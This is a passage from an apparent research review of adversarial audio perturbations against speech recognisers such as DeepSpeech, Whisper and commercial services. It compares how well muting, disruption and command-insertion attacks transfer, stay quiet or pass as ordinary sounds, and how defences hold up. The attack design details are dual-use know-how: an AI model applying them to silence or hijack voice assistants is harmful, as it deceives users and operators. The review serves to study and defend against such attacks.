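Chiquier and colleagues trained their predictive generator without simulating room echo, which they considered unnecessary because strong reverberation already breaks speech recognisers. To test the attack in real rooms, they recorded a person speaking in two areas while loudspeakers played the perturbation. They show a few of the results but give no error rate.

Their argument makes some sense for an untargeted attack. Someone who wants a bad transcript does not care whether the echo or the perturbation ruins it. But it weakens the recordings as evidence for the generator, because errors in an echoing room could occur without it. The generator's own contribution is

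$$\mathrm{WER}(\text{room, perturbation}) - \mathrm{WER}(\text{room, no perturbation})$$

and a few examples cannot measure this reliably. Chiquier and colleagues also played white noise at twice the perturbation's amplitude, which is a useful comparison, but again they report only examples. The 48% error rate from random noise in the AudiDoS test shows how misleading a room result can be without such a baseline.

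Newer recognisers also make it less safe to rely on echo. In Liu and colleagues' apartment tests, the words after the inserted phrase had a WER of only 1% to 4%, even with a loud air conditioner running. The victim's speech may have come from close to the laptop, so this was not a severe test of echo, but it shows that ordinary indoor conditions do not always make a recogniser fail.

Echo could also weaken the perturbation, since the generator shapes each half-second of it to fit the speech it predicts. Chiquier and colleagues do not say whether the generator ran live during these recordings, with its microphone picking up its own output, or whether they computed the perturbation beforehand from clean speech. The recordings make it plausible that the attack works in a room, but the 80.2% WER on DeepSpeech comes only from digital tests.

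### The timing requirements that remain

Each of these attacks has a looser timing requirement than Carlini and Wagner's, in which the attacker had to align individual samples with the speech.

| Attack | Timing that the researchers varied | What the attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPulse | Any start that keeps the sound inside a clip of 1 to 1.75 seconds | Play the whole sound during the utterance |
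| AudioFool | Cyclic shifts of a continuous sound | Keep the sound playing throughout the speech |
| GhostPrefix | Up to two seconds of silence on either side of the sound | Play it at the start of speech or in a pause |
| Camouflage generator | Extra delay after training | Follow the speech with a roughly known delay |

For the last row, Chiquier and colleagues trained a generator for no delay and then played its output late. The WER fell, even after they accounted for the perturbation covering less of the speech. They describe the fall as moderate, so the generator tolerates some timing error but still depends on timing.

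VRIFLE is also limited, because its designers randomised the timing only within a preset range. They call the attack "synchronization-aided", a more modest term than "synchronisation-free".

AudioFool comes closest to removing the timing requirement, but it can only cause errors in a one-word classifier. AdvPulse can force a chosen label when played at almost any moment during a short clip, if the attacker knows the true label. Liu and colleagues call GhostPrefix "truly synchronization-free" and consider it an advance on AdvPulse because the sound does not have to overlap with an utterance. Their attack gives far more control over the text, but the sound must play before the speech or in a gap rather than during it.

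Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could play the sound periodically instead of waiting for the right moment. Suppose a one-second sound repeats after every two seconds of silence. If people start speaking at random times, two thirds of utterances will begin during the silence, as in training. But the next repetition will start within two seconds, while most speakers are still talking. Longer gaps would reduce this overlap, but more utterances would begin too long after the last sound. Periodic playback might still work if the sounds are effective even when they overlap with speech. An experiment with controlled starting times could test this.

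## Tests on recognisers the perturbation was not optimised against

In most of the room and car tests, researchers attacked the same recogniser they had used to compute the sound. Someone who wants to shield a private conversation cannot do this, because they do not know which software an eavesdropper uses. Jin and colleagues, who designed AudioShield to protect online calls, assume that the user has no access to the eavesdropper's recogniser, its weights or its output. Without seeing the transcript, the user cannot tell whether a sound has worked, whereas someone attacking a voice assistant notices when a sound fails and can try another.

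A universal perturbation is meant to work across utterances, but not necessarily across recognisers. Let $S_M(v, x)$ be 1 if the perturbation $v$ succeeds on the utterance $x$ with recogniser $M$, and 0 otherwise. Training on recogniser $A$ aims to make $\mathbb{E}_x\, S_A(v, x)$ large, but does not measure $\mathbb{E}_x\, S_B(v, x)$, the success rate on another recogniser $B$. Some researchers use "transfer" for both new speech and new recognisers, but a perturbation can work on new speech and fail completely on new recognisers. The muting sounds from Raina and colleagues worked on over 92% of clips from collections not used in training, but on no clips with other sizes of Whisper.

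### Disruption on WaveNet and wav2vec 2.0

Neekhara and colleagues trained perturbations on DeepSpeech, then tested them on a public recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional network. They used the same unseen clips for both recognisers.

| Mean relative loudness | Success on DeepSpeech (source) | Success on WaveNet | Mean CER on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 27.0% | 0.37 |
| −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 31.2% | 0.40 |
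| −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 42.1% | 0.47 |
| −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 63.3% | 0.60 |

When transferred from DeepSpeech to WaveNet, the quietest perturbation in the table kept 37% of its success rate, and the loudest kept 72%. Increasing the loudness stopped improving the success rate at −32 dB on DeepSpeech, but was still improving it at −30 dB on WaveNet. An attacker who does not know the recogniser therefore has a reason to use a louder perturbation than tests on DeepSpeech would suggest.

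Neekhara and colleagues compared their perturbation with random noise on DeepSpeech but not on WaveNet, so noise in general could account for some of the 63.3%, though probably only a small part. In the experiments by Chiquier and colleagues, noise at −26 dB raised DeepSpeech's WER only from 11.3% to 28.4%, and a CER above 0.5 requires far more damage than that. Quieter noise could explain most of the WaveNet result only if that recogniser were unusually fragile.

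Chiquier and colleagues tested their predictive generator, without retraining it, on wav2vec 2.0. The online gradient attack had access to the weights of each recogniser it attacked.

| Sound added to the speech | Peak relative to speech | WER on DeepSpeech | WER on wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Random noise | −42 dB | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| Random noise | −26 dB | 28.4% | 22.0% |
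| Random noise | −20 dB | 47.1% | 70.3% |
| Online gradient attack | −42 dB | 20.5% | 44.4% |
| Predictive attack, trained on DeepSpeech | −42 dB | 80.2% | 28.0% |

The generator added 68.9 percentage points of error on DeepSpeech and 24.2 on wav2vec 2.0, so about a third of its effect transferred. Equally loud noise had almost no effect, which shows that something in the generator's output besides its loudness disrupts both recognisers.

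Chiquier and colleagues write that only the online gradient attack outperformed theirs on wav2vec 2.0, but they overlook the loudest noise, which reached 70.3%. That noise had 12.5 times the amplitude of the perturbation, so the result does not contradict their claim to disrupt speech with a quiet sound. But the generator beat even this noise on DeepSpeech and did much worse than it on wav2vec 2.0, which the generator was not trained against. The noise also needs no training or lead time, and it covers the first 2.5 seconds of speech, which the generator does not.

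The gradient attack also reverses its position. On DeepSpeech, the generator did far better than a perturbation fitted to speech that had already passed. On wav2vec 2.0, the outdated perturbation did better, because it was at least fitted to the right recogniser. Knowing the recogniser was worth more there than anticipating the speech. (The gradient attack took over three seconds to compute, so nobody could have run it live in this form.)

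It is unclear how readable the wav2vec 2.0 transcripts remained. The reported CER under the predictive attack is 6.4%, compared with 51.4% on DeepSpeech, which would mean that most of the wrong words were only slightly misspelt. But the WER on wav2vec 2.0 is between 4.3 and 4.9 times the CER in every condition, from clean speech to an offline attack with a WER of 94.5%. Heavier damage should lower this ratio by changing more letters in each wrong word, as it did on DeepSpeech. The nearly constant ratio is close to the average length of an English word, so the reported CER may be the number of word errors divided by the number of characters.

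### Transfer between related recognisers

In 2026, Xie and colleagues trained a fixed perturbation and their predictive generator, Semantic Gambit, against wav2vec 2.0, then tested both on HuBERT and Whisper-small. Like wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT uses CTC, takes the raw waveform as input and learned from unlabelled speech before fine-tuning. The table shows the mean WER over 12 combinations of delay and length of earlier speech.

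| Recogniser | Clean speech | Fixed perturbation | Predictive generator with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (source) | 2.0% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| HuBERT | 2.0% | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| Whisper-small | about 4% | 4.6% | 4.4% |

The fixed sound added 57% as much error on HuBERT as on wav2vec 2.0, and the generator added 48% as much. The generator still caused more error on average, but mostly when it had no delay. With a one-second delay, the only tested delay long enough for its language model to run, it averaged 9.1%, compared with 7.7% for the fixed sound. Prediction therefore gave little advantage to a live attacker who did not know the recogniser.

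Transfer also depended on which model the researchers trained against. Generators trained on HuBERT averaged 8.4% on wav2vec 2.0, less than generators trained on wav2vec 2.0 averaged on HuBERT. Xie and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining make weaknesses found in HuBERT more specific to it, but they did not test this directly.

Neither attack had much effect on Whisper. In the three seconds the perturbation covered, the median WER was zero in every combination. Replacing the language model's forecast with a transcript of the upcoming words did not help, and neither did training on HuBERT. Xie and colleagues conclude that the gap is due to Whisper's architecture, since its decoder can use surrounding words to correct damaged sounds and its encoder also receives clean audio from before and after the perturbation.

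That conclusion is broader than the evidence. Whisper also differs from the other two in its training data and in taking a spectrogram as input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decoder. Whisper is not immune to quiet sounds either. Olivier and Raj disrupted it with per-utterance perturbations 40 dB below the speech, which is 20 dB quieter than Xie and colleagues allowed. A louder fixed sound has also transferred in the opposite direction, since DUAP, which Sun, Jin and colleagues computed on Whisper-small, disrupted every test clip on the CTC recogniser DeepSpeech2. The result on Whisper is best read as applying to short perturbations with a hundredth of the power of the speech.

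### Muting across sizes of Whisper

The different sizes of Whisper have the same basic design, but Raina and colleagues found that muting did not transfer between them. They tested the sound optimised for the tiny model on the base, small and medium models, and the sound optimised for the medium model on the three smaller ones. In all six tests, the muting rate was 0% and the transcripts kept their normal average length.

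Their explanation is that the end-of-text token has no natural sound, so each model may have its own arbitrary sound for it. The word "boy", by contrast, sounds the same whichever model transcribes it, so every model must link similar audio to it.

To test this, they compared the vectors that each model uses to score possible next tokens. For a token $r$ in model $m$, let $\rho_m(r)$ be the list of similarities between its vector and the vectors of all tokens with a real pronunciation. The difference between two models is then

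$$s(r) = \|\rho_m(r) - \rho_n(r)\|_2$$

Raina and colleagues expected a shared muting sound to exist if the end-of-text token's difference was no more than two standard deviations above the average for pronounceable tokens. For the English-only tiny and base models, that average was 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.4, which put the limit at 6.3. The end-of-text token's difference was 12.1.

They then tried to find shared sounds by training on several English-only models at once, and kept the best of three runs. The table gives the muting rates.

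| Models in training | Starting point | tiny | base | small | medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny, base | Random | 99.4% | about 0% | – | – |
| tiny, base | Sound for base | 0% | 98.8% | – | – |
| tiny, base, small | Random | 98.4% | 99.1% | 0% | – |
| tiny, base, small | Sound for small | 0% | 0% | 99.2% | – |
| All four | Random | 95.1% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

No sound muted every model it was trained on, but two sounds each muted a pair of models. These results do not fit the explanation well. Both successful pairs, tiny with base and tiny with medium, are above the threshold, so a shared sound should have been unlikely. But five of the six failed direct tests used pairs of multilingual models below the threshold.

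The failures may have more to do with the search. Training on tiny and base alone did not produce a sound that worked on both, but adding the small model did, so a shared sound existed and the earlier runs missed it. Raina and colleagues tested these sounds only on models used to train them. Their results show that one sound can sometimes work on two known models, but they do not show whether training on several models helps against an unknown one.

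### Commercial services

Companies that sell transcription do not publish their models' weights, so researchers compute a perturbation on a local substitute and hope it transfers. In *AdvDDoS*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2023) presented what they describe as the first universal attack on commercial recognisers that needs no queries. They tested it on services from Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and on assistants from Apple, iFlytek and Google. On Tencent's service, the WER was 83.3% and the success rate 53.3%.

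AdvDDoS pushes speech towards the acoustic features of a chosen target, in the expectation that such features will affect many recognisers. DUAP and AudioShield use related methods that also train the perturbation towards a target, but they are untargeted in the sense that any sufficiently wrong transcript counts as a success. Sun, Jin and colleagues classify AdvDDoS as untargeted too.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues instead used CommanderUAP to try to make commercial services output a chosen command. The table compares results on three services that more than one study tested. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the speech relative to that of the perturbation, so negative values mean the perturbation was more powerful. The AdvDDoS figures come from a retest by Sun, Jin and colleagues.

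| Attack | What counts as success | Signal-to-noise ratio | Tencent | Alibaba | iFlytek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDDoS, retested | CER of at least 0.5 | −10.2 dB | 18.0% | 54.4% | 37.3% |
| DUAP | CER of at least 0.5 | −7.0 dB | 84.0% | 84.2% | 60.0% |
| CommanderUAP | Command appears at least once | +0.6 dB | 13.2% | 24.6% | 66.6% |

AdvDDoS succeeded against Tencent's service on 53.3% of clips in the original study and 18.0% in the retest. The studies may have used different speech, loudness or success criteria, and Tencent may have changed its model between them. A company can replace its recogniser without notice, so anyone relying on such a sound for privacy could lose that protection.

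**DUAP.** Sun, Jin and colleagues used only one speech recogniser, Whisper-small, as a substitute. They also had the sound impersonate a chosen speaker, and for this they trained on three speaker-recognition models at once. The losses of these models have different scales, so a simple average could let one model dominate. They therefore tracked the running mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each model's loss $L_k$ and minimised the average of

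$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{L_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

A model influences the update only when its loss is above its recent average. On three speaker-recognition models not used in training, at least 99.9% of clips passed as the chosen speaker out of 81 candidates. This normalisation was not compared with a simple average. The earlier single-model attacks that transferred poorly were also 19 to 29 dB quieter, so it is uncertain how much using several models helped.

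The results on speech recognisers have a similar problem, because DUAP has about five times the power of the speech and Sun, Jin and colleagues did not test ordinary noise or another person's voice at that level. The AdvDDoS retest partly makes up for this missing control. AdvDDoS had about twice the power of DUAP but did worse on all three services, so loudness alone does not explain DUAP's success.

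AudioShield is designed to avoid such loud noise, but works only on the user's own speech. Jin and colleagues report that it protected over 75% of clips on services from Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba. It outperformed AdvDDoS by between 5.5 percentage points (on iFlytek) and 27.9 (on Google). On average, it protected 87.5% of clips in real-time tests and 69% when the researchers played the protected speech through a loudspeaker.

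The two-stage version of CommanderUAP, which erases the speech and writes the command separately, transferred poorly. For commercial services, Sun, Zhao and colleagues dropped the erasing stage, repeated the command two or three times within each 2.5-second clip and allowed the perturbation to be more audible. They also set a random 30% of its samples to zero at each training step so that it would not depend on fine details.

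Success rates varied greatly between commands. "Take a picture" worked on 71% of clips on Alibaba and 4% on Tencent, while "turn on the light" worked on 5% on Alibaba and 59% on Tencent. On Baidu, which the table omits, the average success rate over five commands was 48.6%.

The modified sounds succeeded only 31.4% of the time on Kaldi, the recogniser used to compute them, and more often on iFlytek and Baidu, although perturbations normally work best on the recogniser used to compute them. A likely explanation is that iFlytek and Baidu were transcribing an audible command. Sun, Zhao and colleagues note that people can clearly hear the command in perturbations made without the erasing stage, and these were about as powerful as the speech. The researchers did not test a plain recording of the command at the same level, which would have shown how much the optimisation added.

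All these attacks use one sound for all speech. Transfer can be much easier without that requirement. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) computes a new perturbation for each recording, using several different substitute recognisers. It succeeded every time on four online services, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 21.9 dB, which makes its perturbations 29 dB quieter relative to the speech than DUAP's. Commercial recognisers are therefore vulnerable to fairly quiet sounds, at least when the attacker has the recording.

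### Whether a chosen outcome transfers less well

When an attack makes a recogniser output a chosen text very different from what was said, it also disrupts the transcript, so its targeted success rate on any one recogniser cannot exceed its disruption rate. It does not follow that targeted attacks lose a larger share of their success when the recogniser changes.

The evidence from quiet sounds suggests that targeted attacks transfer less well than disruption. Muting, a targeted attack that aims for an empty transcript, had no success when transferred between sizes of Whisper. Disruption kept between a third and three quarters of its effect when transferred from DeepSpeech to WaveNet, from DeepSpeech to wav2vec 2.0 and from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT. Xie and colleagues also cite earlier work that found targeted attacks unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers. But the muting and disruption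 tests used different recognisers, and disruption also failed to transfer from wav2vec 2.0 to Whisper.

Among the commercial services, Tencent and Alibaba were far more vulnerable to disruption than to command insertion, but on iFlytek CommanderUAP inserted a command slightly more often than the more powerful DUAP disrupted the transcript. CommanderUAP's success criterion is lenient, because the speaker's own words could remain alongside the command. DUAP's speaker recognition results also show that a chosen outcome can transfer almost perfectly when it is one label from a fixed list.

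Control over the transcript probably transfers less well than disruption, but this has not been established. A direct test would count how often an unfamiliar recogniser outputs the phrase that a perturbation was trained towards. Sun, Jin and colleagues could have done this with DUAP, but they report only whether the transcript was wrong enough. What counts as a failure also depends on the goal. Tencent's service often returned "null" for CommanderUAP's noisy audio, which is useless for issuing a command but would suit someone hiding a conversation.

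## Loudness measurements and listening tests

Louder perturbations often worked better on unfamiliar recognisers, but they are more likely to annoy people or make them suspicious. Nearly all of the studies limit loudness, but they measure it differently, and few included listening tests.

### Converting the loudness limits

Neekhara et al. and Lu et al. report relative loudness, which compares the peak amplitude of the perturbation with that of the speech. Chiquier et al. capped their camouflage sound at 0.008 times the peak amplitude of the speech, which is a relative loudness of about −42 dB ($20\log_{10} 0.008$).

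The attacks on Whisper instead limit the sample values themselves, on a scale where full amplitude is 1. Converting such a limit requires the level of the speech. Lu and colleagues' full-amplitude perturbations, at +6.0 dB on LibriSpeech's standard test set and +6.9 dB on the harder one, show that the speech peaked that far below full amplitude. A perturbation that reaches a limit $L$ on the harder set therefore has a relative loudness of

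$$20\log_{10} L + 6.9 \text{ dB}$$

Raina and colleagues used a limit of 0.02 on this set to mute Whisper, which comes to about −27 dB.

| Attack | Limit on the perturbation | Peak relative to speech |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage generator | 0.008 times the speech peak | −42 dB |
| Fixed perturbation on DeepSpeech | 100 to 400 out of 32,768 | −42 to −30 dB |
| Fixed chosen text, additive | Full amplitude | −8 to +7 dB |
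| Fixed chosen text, prepended | 2,000 out of 32,768 to full amplitude | −31 to +1 dB |
| Muting Whisper | 0.02 | About −27 dB |
| Muting Whisper, quieter version | 0.005 | About −40 dB |
| GhostPrefix, inserted phrase | 0.02 to 0.03 | About −28 to −24 dB |
| GhostPrefix, replaced transcript | 0.05 | About −20 dB |

The last four rows assume speech as loud as LibriSpeech's. On quieter recordings, the same limit allows a perturbation that is louder relative to the speech. Neekhara and colleagues' figures imply that Common Voice clips peak at about 38% of full amplitude, where a limit of 0.02 would correspond to −25 dB.

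Studies that report a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compare average power instead of peaks. If $C_x$ and $C_\delta$ are the differences, in decibels, between the peak and average levels of the speech and the perturbation, then

$$\mathrm{SNR} = -\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) - (C_x - C_\delta)$$

Speech has brief peaks and many quiet moments, so $C_x$ is large, while noise that stays close to its limit has a small $C_\delta$. For example, if $C_x$ were 15 dB and $C_\delta$ were 5 dB, a perturbation at −42 dB would have an SNR of 32 dB. An exact conversion requires the recordings, so the table leaves out attacks that report only power, such as DUAP.

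Lu and colleagues' loudest additive perturbations had 50 times the amplitude allowed for muting Whisper. Much of this difference comes from their choice to ignore loudness. The sound they prepended to make an attention model return an empty transcript averaged −30 dB on the harder test set, slightly quieter than the muting limit, but it lasted six times as long.

### Two attacks at −42 dB

The camouflage sound and Neekhara and colleagues' quietest fixed perturbation have almost the same relative loudness, and both disrupted a version of DeepSpeech. The camouflage sound produced a CER of 51.4%, compared with 64% for the fixed perturbation. The experiments differ in too many ways to conclude from these results that predicting the speech gave no advantage.

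Chiquier and colleagues tested on audiobook recordings, while Neekhara and colleagues used short clips from volunteers. The two versions of DeepSpeech also came from different developers. A recogniser that already makes many mistakes on a set of recordings may be easier to disrupt. Only Chiquier and colleagues' figure includes the recogniser's ordinary mistakes, a CER of 3.6% on clean speech, because Neekhara and colleagues used the recogniser's own transcript as the reference. Subtracting 3.6 points would not make the figures comparable, because some of the words the attack disrupted would have been wrong anyway.

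The attacks also differ in coverage, because the fixed perturbation started at the beginning of the recording, while the camouflage generator left the first 2.5 seconds unchanged. Clips in LibriSpeech's harder test set average about six seconds, so the generator would miss about 40% of a typical one. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same recordings and recogniser, and score the covered part separately.

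The two studies roughly agree on how much extra loudness helps. Chiquier and colleagues found that the error rate rose linearly with amplitude up to about 0.02 times the speech peak, or −34 dB. In Neekhara and colleagues' study, the success rate stopped improving at −32 dB.

### What a peak level leaves out

A peak level describes only the largest sample. A one-sample click with an amplitude of 0.02 has the same peak as 0.64 seconds of noise that alternates between 0.02 and −0.02, but the noise has about 40 dB more energy because it has 10,240 samples at that amplitude.

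The measure also leaves out frequency and timing. People hear some frequencies much better than others, and loud speech can mask a quieter sound at nearby frequencies. The same noise may be inaudible during a vowel and obvious in the pause after it. For this reason, Liu and colleagues note that a perturbation with a low peak may still be audible.

Power-based measures have similar problems. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, cites evidence that neither SNR nor standard measures of waveform size directly reflect human perception, and uses human ratings to find a better measure. For the same reason, *Dompteur* (2021) supplements a form of SNR with a listening test. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), at least five volunteers rated each of 18,000 pairs of original and altered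 music clips to check how well existing measures match human judgement. No study of universal or predictive attacks on speech recognisers has comparable listening data.

Everyday comparisons are only a rough guide to differences in loudness. Neekhara and colleagues repeat a comparison from Carlini and Wagner, which likens a gap of about 32 dB to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. In the AdvPulse experiments, Li and colleagues measured 41 to 43 dB of background noise in a quiet room and 60 to 62 dB for a person's voice, a gap of about 19 dB. In another of their tests, with a louder voice, the gap was about 30 dB.

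### Whether people can still understand the speech

Someone who uses camouflage in a conversation needs the other people to understand them. Chiquier and colleagues asked listeners to transcribe speech with and without the camouflage sound, and the listeners made only 4% more errors with it.

The paper does not report how many people took part in the listening test, how many clips they heard, or whether anyone heard both versions of a sentence. The reported 4% increase in errors is also ambiguous. If people normally get 5% of words wrong, it could mean an error rate of 9% or of 5.2%. Either would be far below the 80.2% WER on DeepSpeech, and a sound at −42 dB is unlikely to drown out nearby speech. It is therefore plausible that people can still follow the conversation, even though the test is poorly documented.

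Louder additive perturbations would need their own listening test. Nobody tested whether people could transcribe speech under Lu and colleagues' perturbations, some of which peaked at twice the level of the speech. If listeners could not make out the words either, those attacks would be closer to ordinary jamming. Prepended sounds avoid this problem because they end before the speech begins.

Speech can be intelligible and still sound altered, so a fuller test would ask about both. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), which studies per-utterance attacks, includes a survey that could serve as a model. The 25 participants were colleagues and friends of the researchers. In one set of questions they judged whether a clip was clean, and in another they transcribed either the original audio or one of four attacked versions. The survey showed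 a small picture of the waveform with each clip, which a new test should leave out because it could help listeners spot the altered clips.

### Whether people can hear the sound

Chiquier and colleagues compare their camouflage to a quiet air conditioner, which implies that people can hear it. Their transcription test did not measure whether listeners noticed it or would find it annoying during a long conversation.

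Listening tests on per-utterance attacks give reason to doubt claims of inaudibility. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* designs perturbations to be quiet enough for the speech to mask them. When the perturbations were also made robust to simulated room echoes, 83% of listeners heard noise, compared with 6% for clean audio. Without the masking step, every listener heard noise. In a direct comparison, listeners judged the masked version less distorted than the unmasked one 91% of the time.

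A fixed perturbation cannot use this technique fully, because its designer does not know which frequencies the speech will contain at each moment. A predictive generator could in principle adapt its perturbation to the speech it predicts, but Chiquier and colleagues limited only the amplitude, so their training did not reward this.

Raina and colleagues kept their muting sound short and quiet to make it hard to notice. To check the limit of 0.02, they compared the sound with speech on a spectrogram of one example. The sound's energy was spread fairly evenly across frequencies, so they expected it to resemble static. They sometimes describe the sound as imperceptible, but did not test this with listeners. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on defences, describes a limit of 500 on the 16-bit scale as "fairly perceptible", and the muting limit is about 655 on the same scale. However, *WaveGuard* describes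 noise played over speech, while the muting sound is played before the speech and so is not masked by it.

Wong and Shen present their lower limits as making the attack less audible, but they inferred this from amplitude alone. Their 12 dB reduction would make a clearly audible sound seem less than half as loud. Whether people would stop noticing it depends on the listening conditions. Even a very faint hiss might stand out through headphones after silence.

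Background noise in a room would probably hide the adversarial sound. If speech reaches the microphone at 60 dB, a sound 40 dB quieter arrives at 20 dB, far below the 41 to 43 dB of noise that Li and colleagues measured in their quiet room. But the same noise could stop the attack from working, so Raina and colleagues warn against setting very low limits on loudness. They also found that larger and multilingual versions of Whisper generally became harder to mute as the sound got quieter or shorter. Wong and Shen tested only two small English-only versions, so quieter sounds may not work as well on the larger and multilingual models that people would most like to mute.

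### Whether the sound seems suspicious

People may hear an attack without recognizing it if they take the sound for something ordinary. Li and colleagues made their AdvPulse sounds resemble birdsong, which could pass for a phone notification. They played the sounds indoors at 50 to 55 dB, about as loud as a notification and quieter than speech.

The birdsong study reports an SNR that compares each sound with the birdsong template, but it did not include a listening test. In the digital tests, the SNR averaged 8.3 dB for speaker recognition and 13.7 dB for spoken commands. For sounds played in rooms, the averages were only 4.7 and 6.0 dB. If the "noise" in this ratio is the change made to the template, the change had a quarter to a third of the template's power in the room versions. Making the sounds robust to echoes and background noise therefore seems to have made them less like birdsong.

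Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid suspicion by playing the sound about as quietly as the background noise. They tested four volumes with one person speaking commands. At 45 dB, the volume closest to the background noise, the attack succeeded in 32 of 50 trials. It succeeded in 47 of 50 at 50 dB and in every trial at 55 and 60 dB.

Liu and colleagues asked people whether their GhostPrefix sounds seemed natural. Without a template, a sound trained to insert or replace text may resemble distorted speech, so they shaped the over-the-air versions to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. The researchers asked twenty online participants to wear headphones and sit somewhere quiet. The participants heard the attack sounds mixed with ordinary ones, such as traffic, alarms and door knocks. The researchers told them that all the clips were normal recordings of everyday sounds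 and did not mention an attack.

Participants rated naturalness from 1 ("completely artificial") to 5 ("completely natural") and unusualness from 1 ("nothing unusual") to 5 ("clearly artificial or manipulated"). The SNR again measures similarity to the template.

| Sound | SNR | Naturalness | Unusualness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sounds | – | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Attack on Whisper-base | 12.6 dB | 2.9 | 2.8 |
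| Attack on Whisper turbo | 25.1 dB | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Attack on Omnilingual model | 17.7 dB | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the sounds can plausibly blend into everyday settings, because the ratings stayed well short of "clearly artificial". That seems generous, since all three averages are on the artificial side of the naturalness scale, where 2 means "mostly artificial" and 3 means "unsure". The listeners gave these ratings even though the researchers had told them the sounds were real.

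The difference in ratings between the attacks and ordinary sounds is probably not due to chance. The ratings had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.5, so even if each person had rated only one clip of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4. The smallest gap in naturalness is 1.2 points. The differences between the three attacks are much less certain. Still, the sound closest to its template by SNR received the lowest naturalness rating, so this kind of similarity is weak evidence that a sound will seem ordinary. AdvPulse's much lower SNRs are therefore also hard to interpret without a listening test.

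The study may still overstate how suspicious the sounds would seem in practice. Participants listened closely through headphones, whereas someone in a meeting might ignore an odd notification. But participants did not hear the sounds repeatedly during a conversation, and repetition could make them more noticeable.

Liu and colleagues also cite their voice assistant demonstration, in which Zoom transcribed the same audio without the inserted phrase, as confirmation that people would not notice the attack. But Zoom uses another speech recogniser, so the result mainly shows that the attack did not transfer to it. A person could fail to hear the phrase and still notice a strange sound.

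People can miss a phrase that a recogniser transcribes. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* reports a test of six per-utterance examples with 25 listeners each. The listeners heard an example three times and then had to choose the hidden phrase from eight options. For five of the six examples, only one or two people chose correctly, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. The researchers also asked separately whether anything sounded abnormal, since a listener can notice a noise without knowing what a recogniser will transcribe.

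## Tests against defended recognisers

Someone who wants a correct transcript, such as the operator of a voice assistant or an eavesdropper on a shielded conversation, can clean the audio before transcription, train the recogniser to tolerate perturbations, or reject recordings that show signs of an attack. A defence can work well against a perturbation computed without it but fail when the attacker adapts by computing a new one with the defence in place. Few published tests of universal and predictive perturbations include an attacker who adapts in this way.

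### What a repeated sound gives away

Because a fixed perturbation is always the same, a defender who obtains a copy can subtract it from recordings, search for it in new audio, or add it to training data so that the recogniser learns to ignore it. Chiquier and colleagues avoided a fixed sound because it could be subtracted, but they did not test subtraction.

*Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations* (Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues, 2020) came closest to a test. They computed a three-second additive sound on DeepSpeech and repeated it throughout online calls to stop surveillance software from identifying the topic. They found that noise cancellation based on a short stretch of speech-free background removed most of the sound's effect, with a small loss of recording quality, but they give no figures and do not name the cancellation method. Ordinary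 noise-reduction software learns only the average spectrum of the noise, so it would not have needed to align anything. The test was also an easy case for the defender, because a device in the microphone added the sound digitally, without room echo.

A defender can deal with unknown timing by trying many alignments, but echo is harder to handle if the defender has a clean copy of the sound but no recording of it from the same room. Let $v$ be the perturbation, $h$ the true room impulse response and $\hat h$ the defender's estimate. Subtraction then leaves

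$$h * v - \hat h * v = (h - \hat h) * v$$

If a defender subtracts only the direct sound of the perturbation, delayed copies from reflections remain. A reflection at half the amplitude of the direct sound is only 6 dB quieter, which could still be enough to disrupt the recogniser. Mathov and colleagues found that scaling a perturbation worked about as well as computing a new one at the new amplitude. In Neekhara and colleagues' tests on DeepSpeech, halving the amplitude limit from 400 to 200 lowered the success rate by less than eight percentage points. A defender could also estimate and subtract the echoes, as echo cancellers in conference phones do, but none of these studies tried this on a perturbation.

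Mathov and colleagues suggest playing the sound only while the person is speaking, so that an eavesdropper cannot record it alone, and giving each device a different sound. Liu and colleagues propose, but did not test, a defence that uses the repetition in GhostPrefix. A transcription service could compare the first second of many incoming streams and flag any opening that keeps recurring. Real phone notifications and car horns might cause false alarms because the attack imitates them. The service would also have to delay the transcript while it checked the opening.

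It is also untested whether someone with a copy of the generator could remove a predictive perturbation, but removal has been studied for perturbations that hide a speaker's identity. *On the Generation and Removal of Speaker Adversarial Perturbation for Voice-Privacy Protection* (2024) trained a removal network together with the generator and could restore the original speech. An eavesdropper would have a harder task because the generator would not have been designed to make removal possible. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) tested cleaning methods that used no knowledge of the generator, and these weakened the disguise but did not restore the original speech. All of these methods raised the WER on the output of one generator.

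### Denoising and adversarial training

Chiquier and colleagues tested their camouflage generator against two defences on DeepSpeech. One was a denoiser, a network that tries to remove everything except speech before the audio reaches the recogniser. The other was adversarial training, which changes the recogniser's weights $\psi$ by training it on attacked speech:

$$\min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \ell_\psi(x+\delta,\, y)$$

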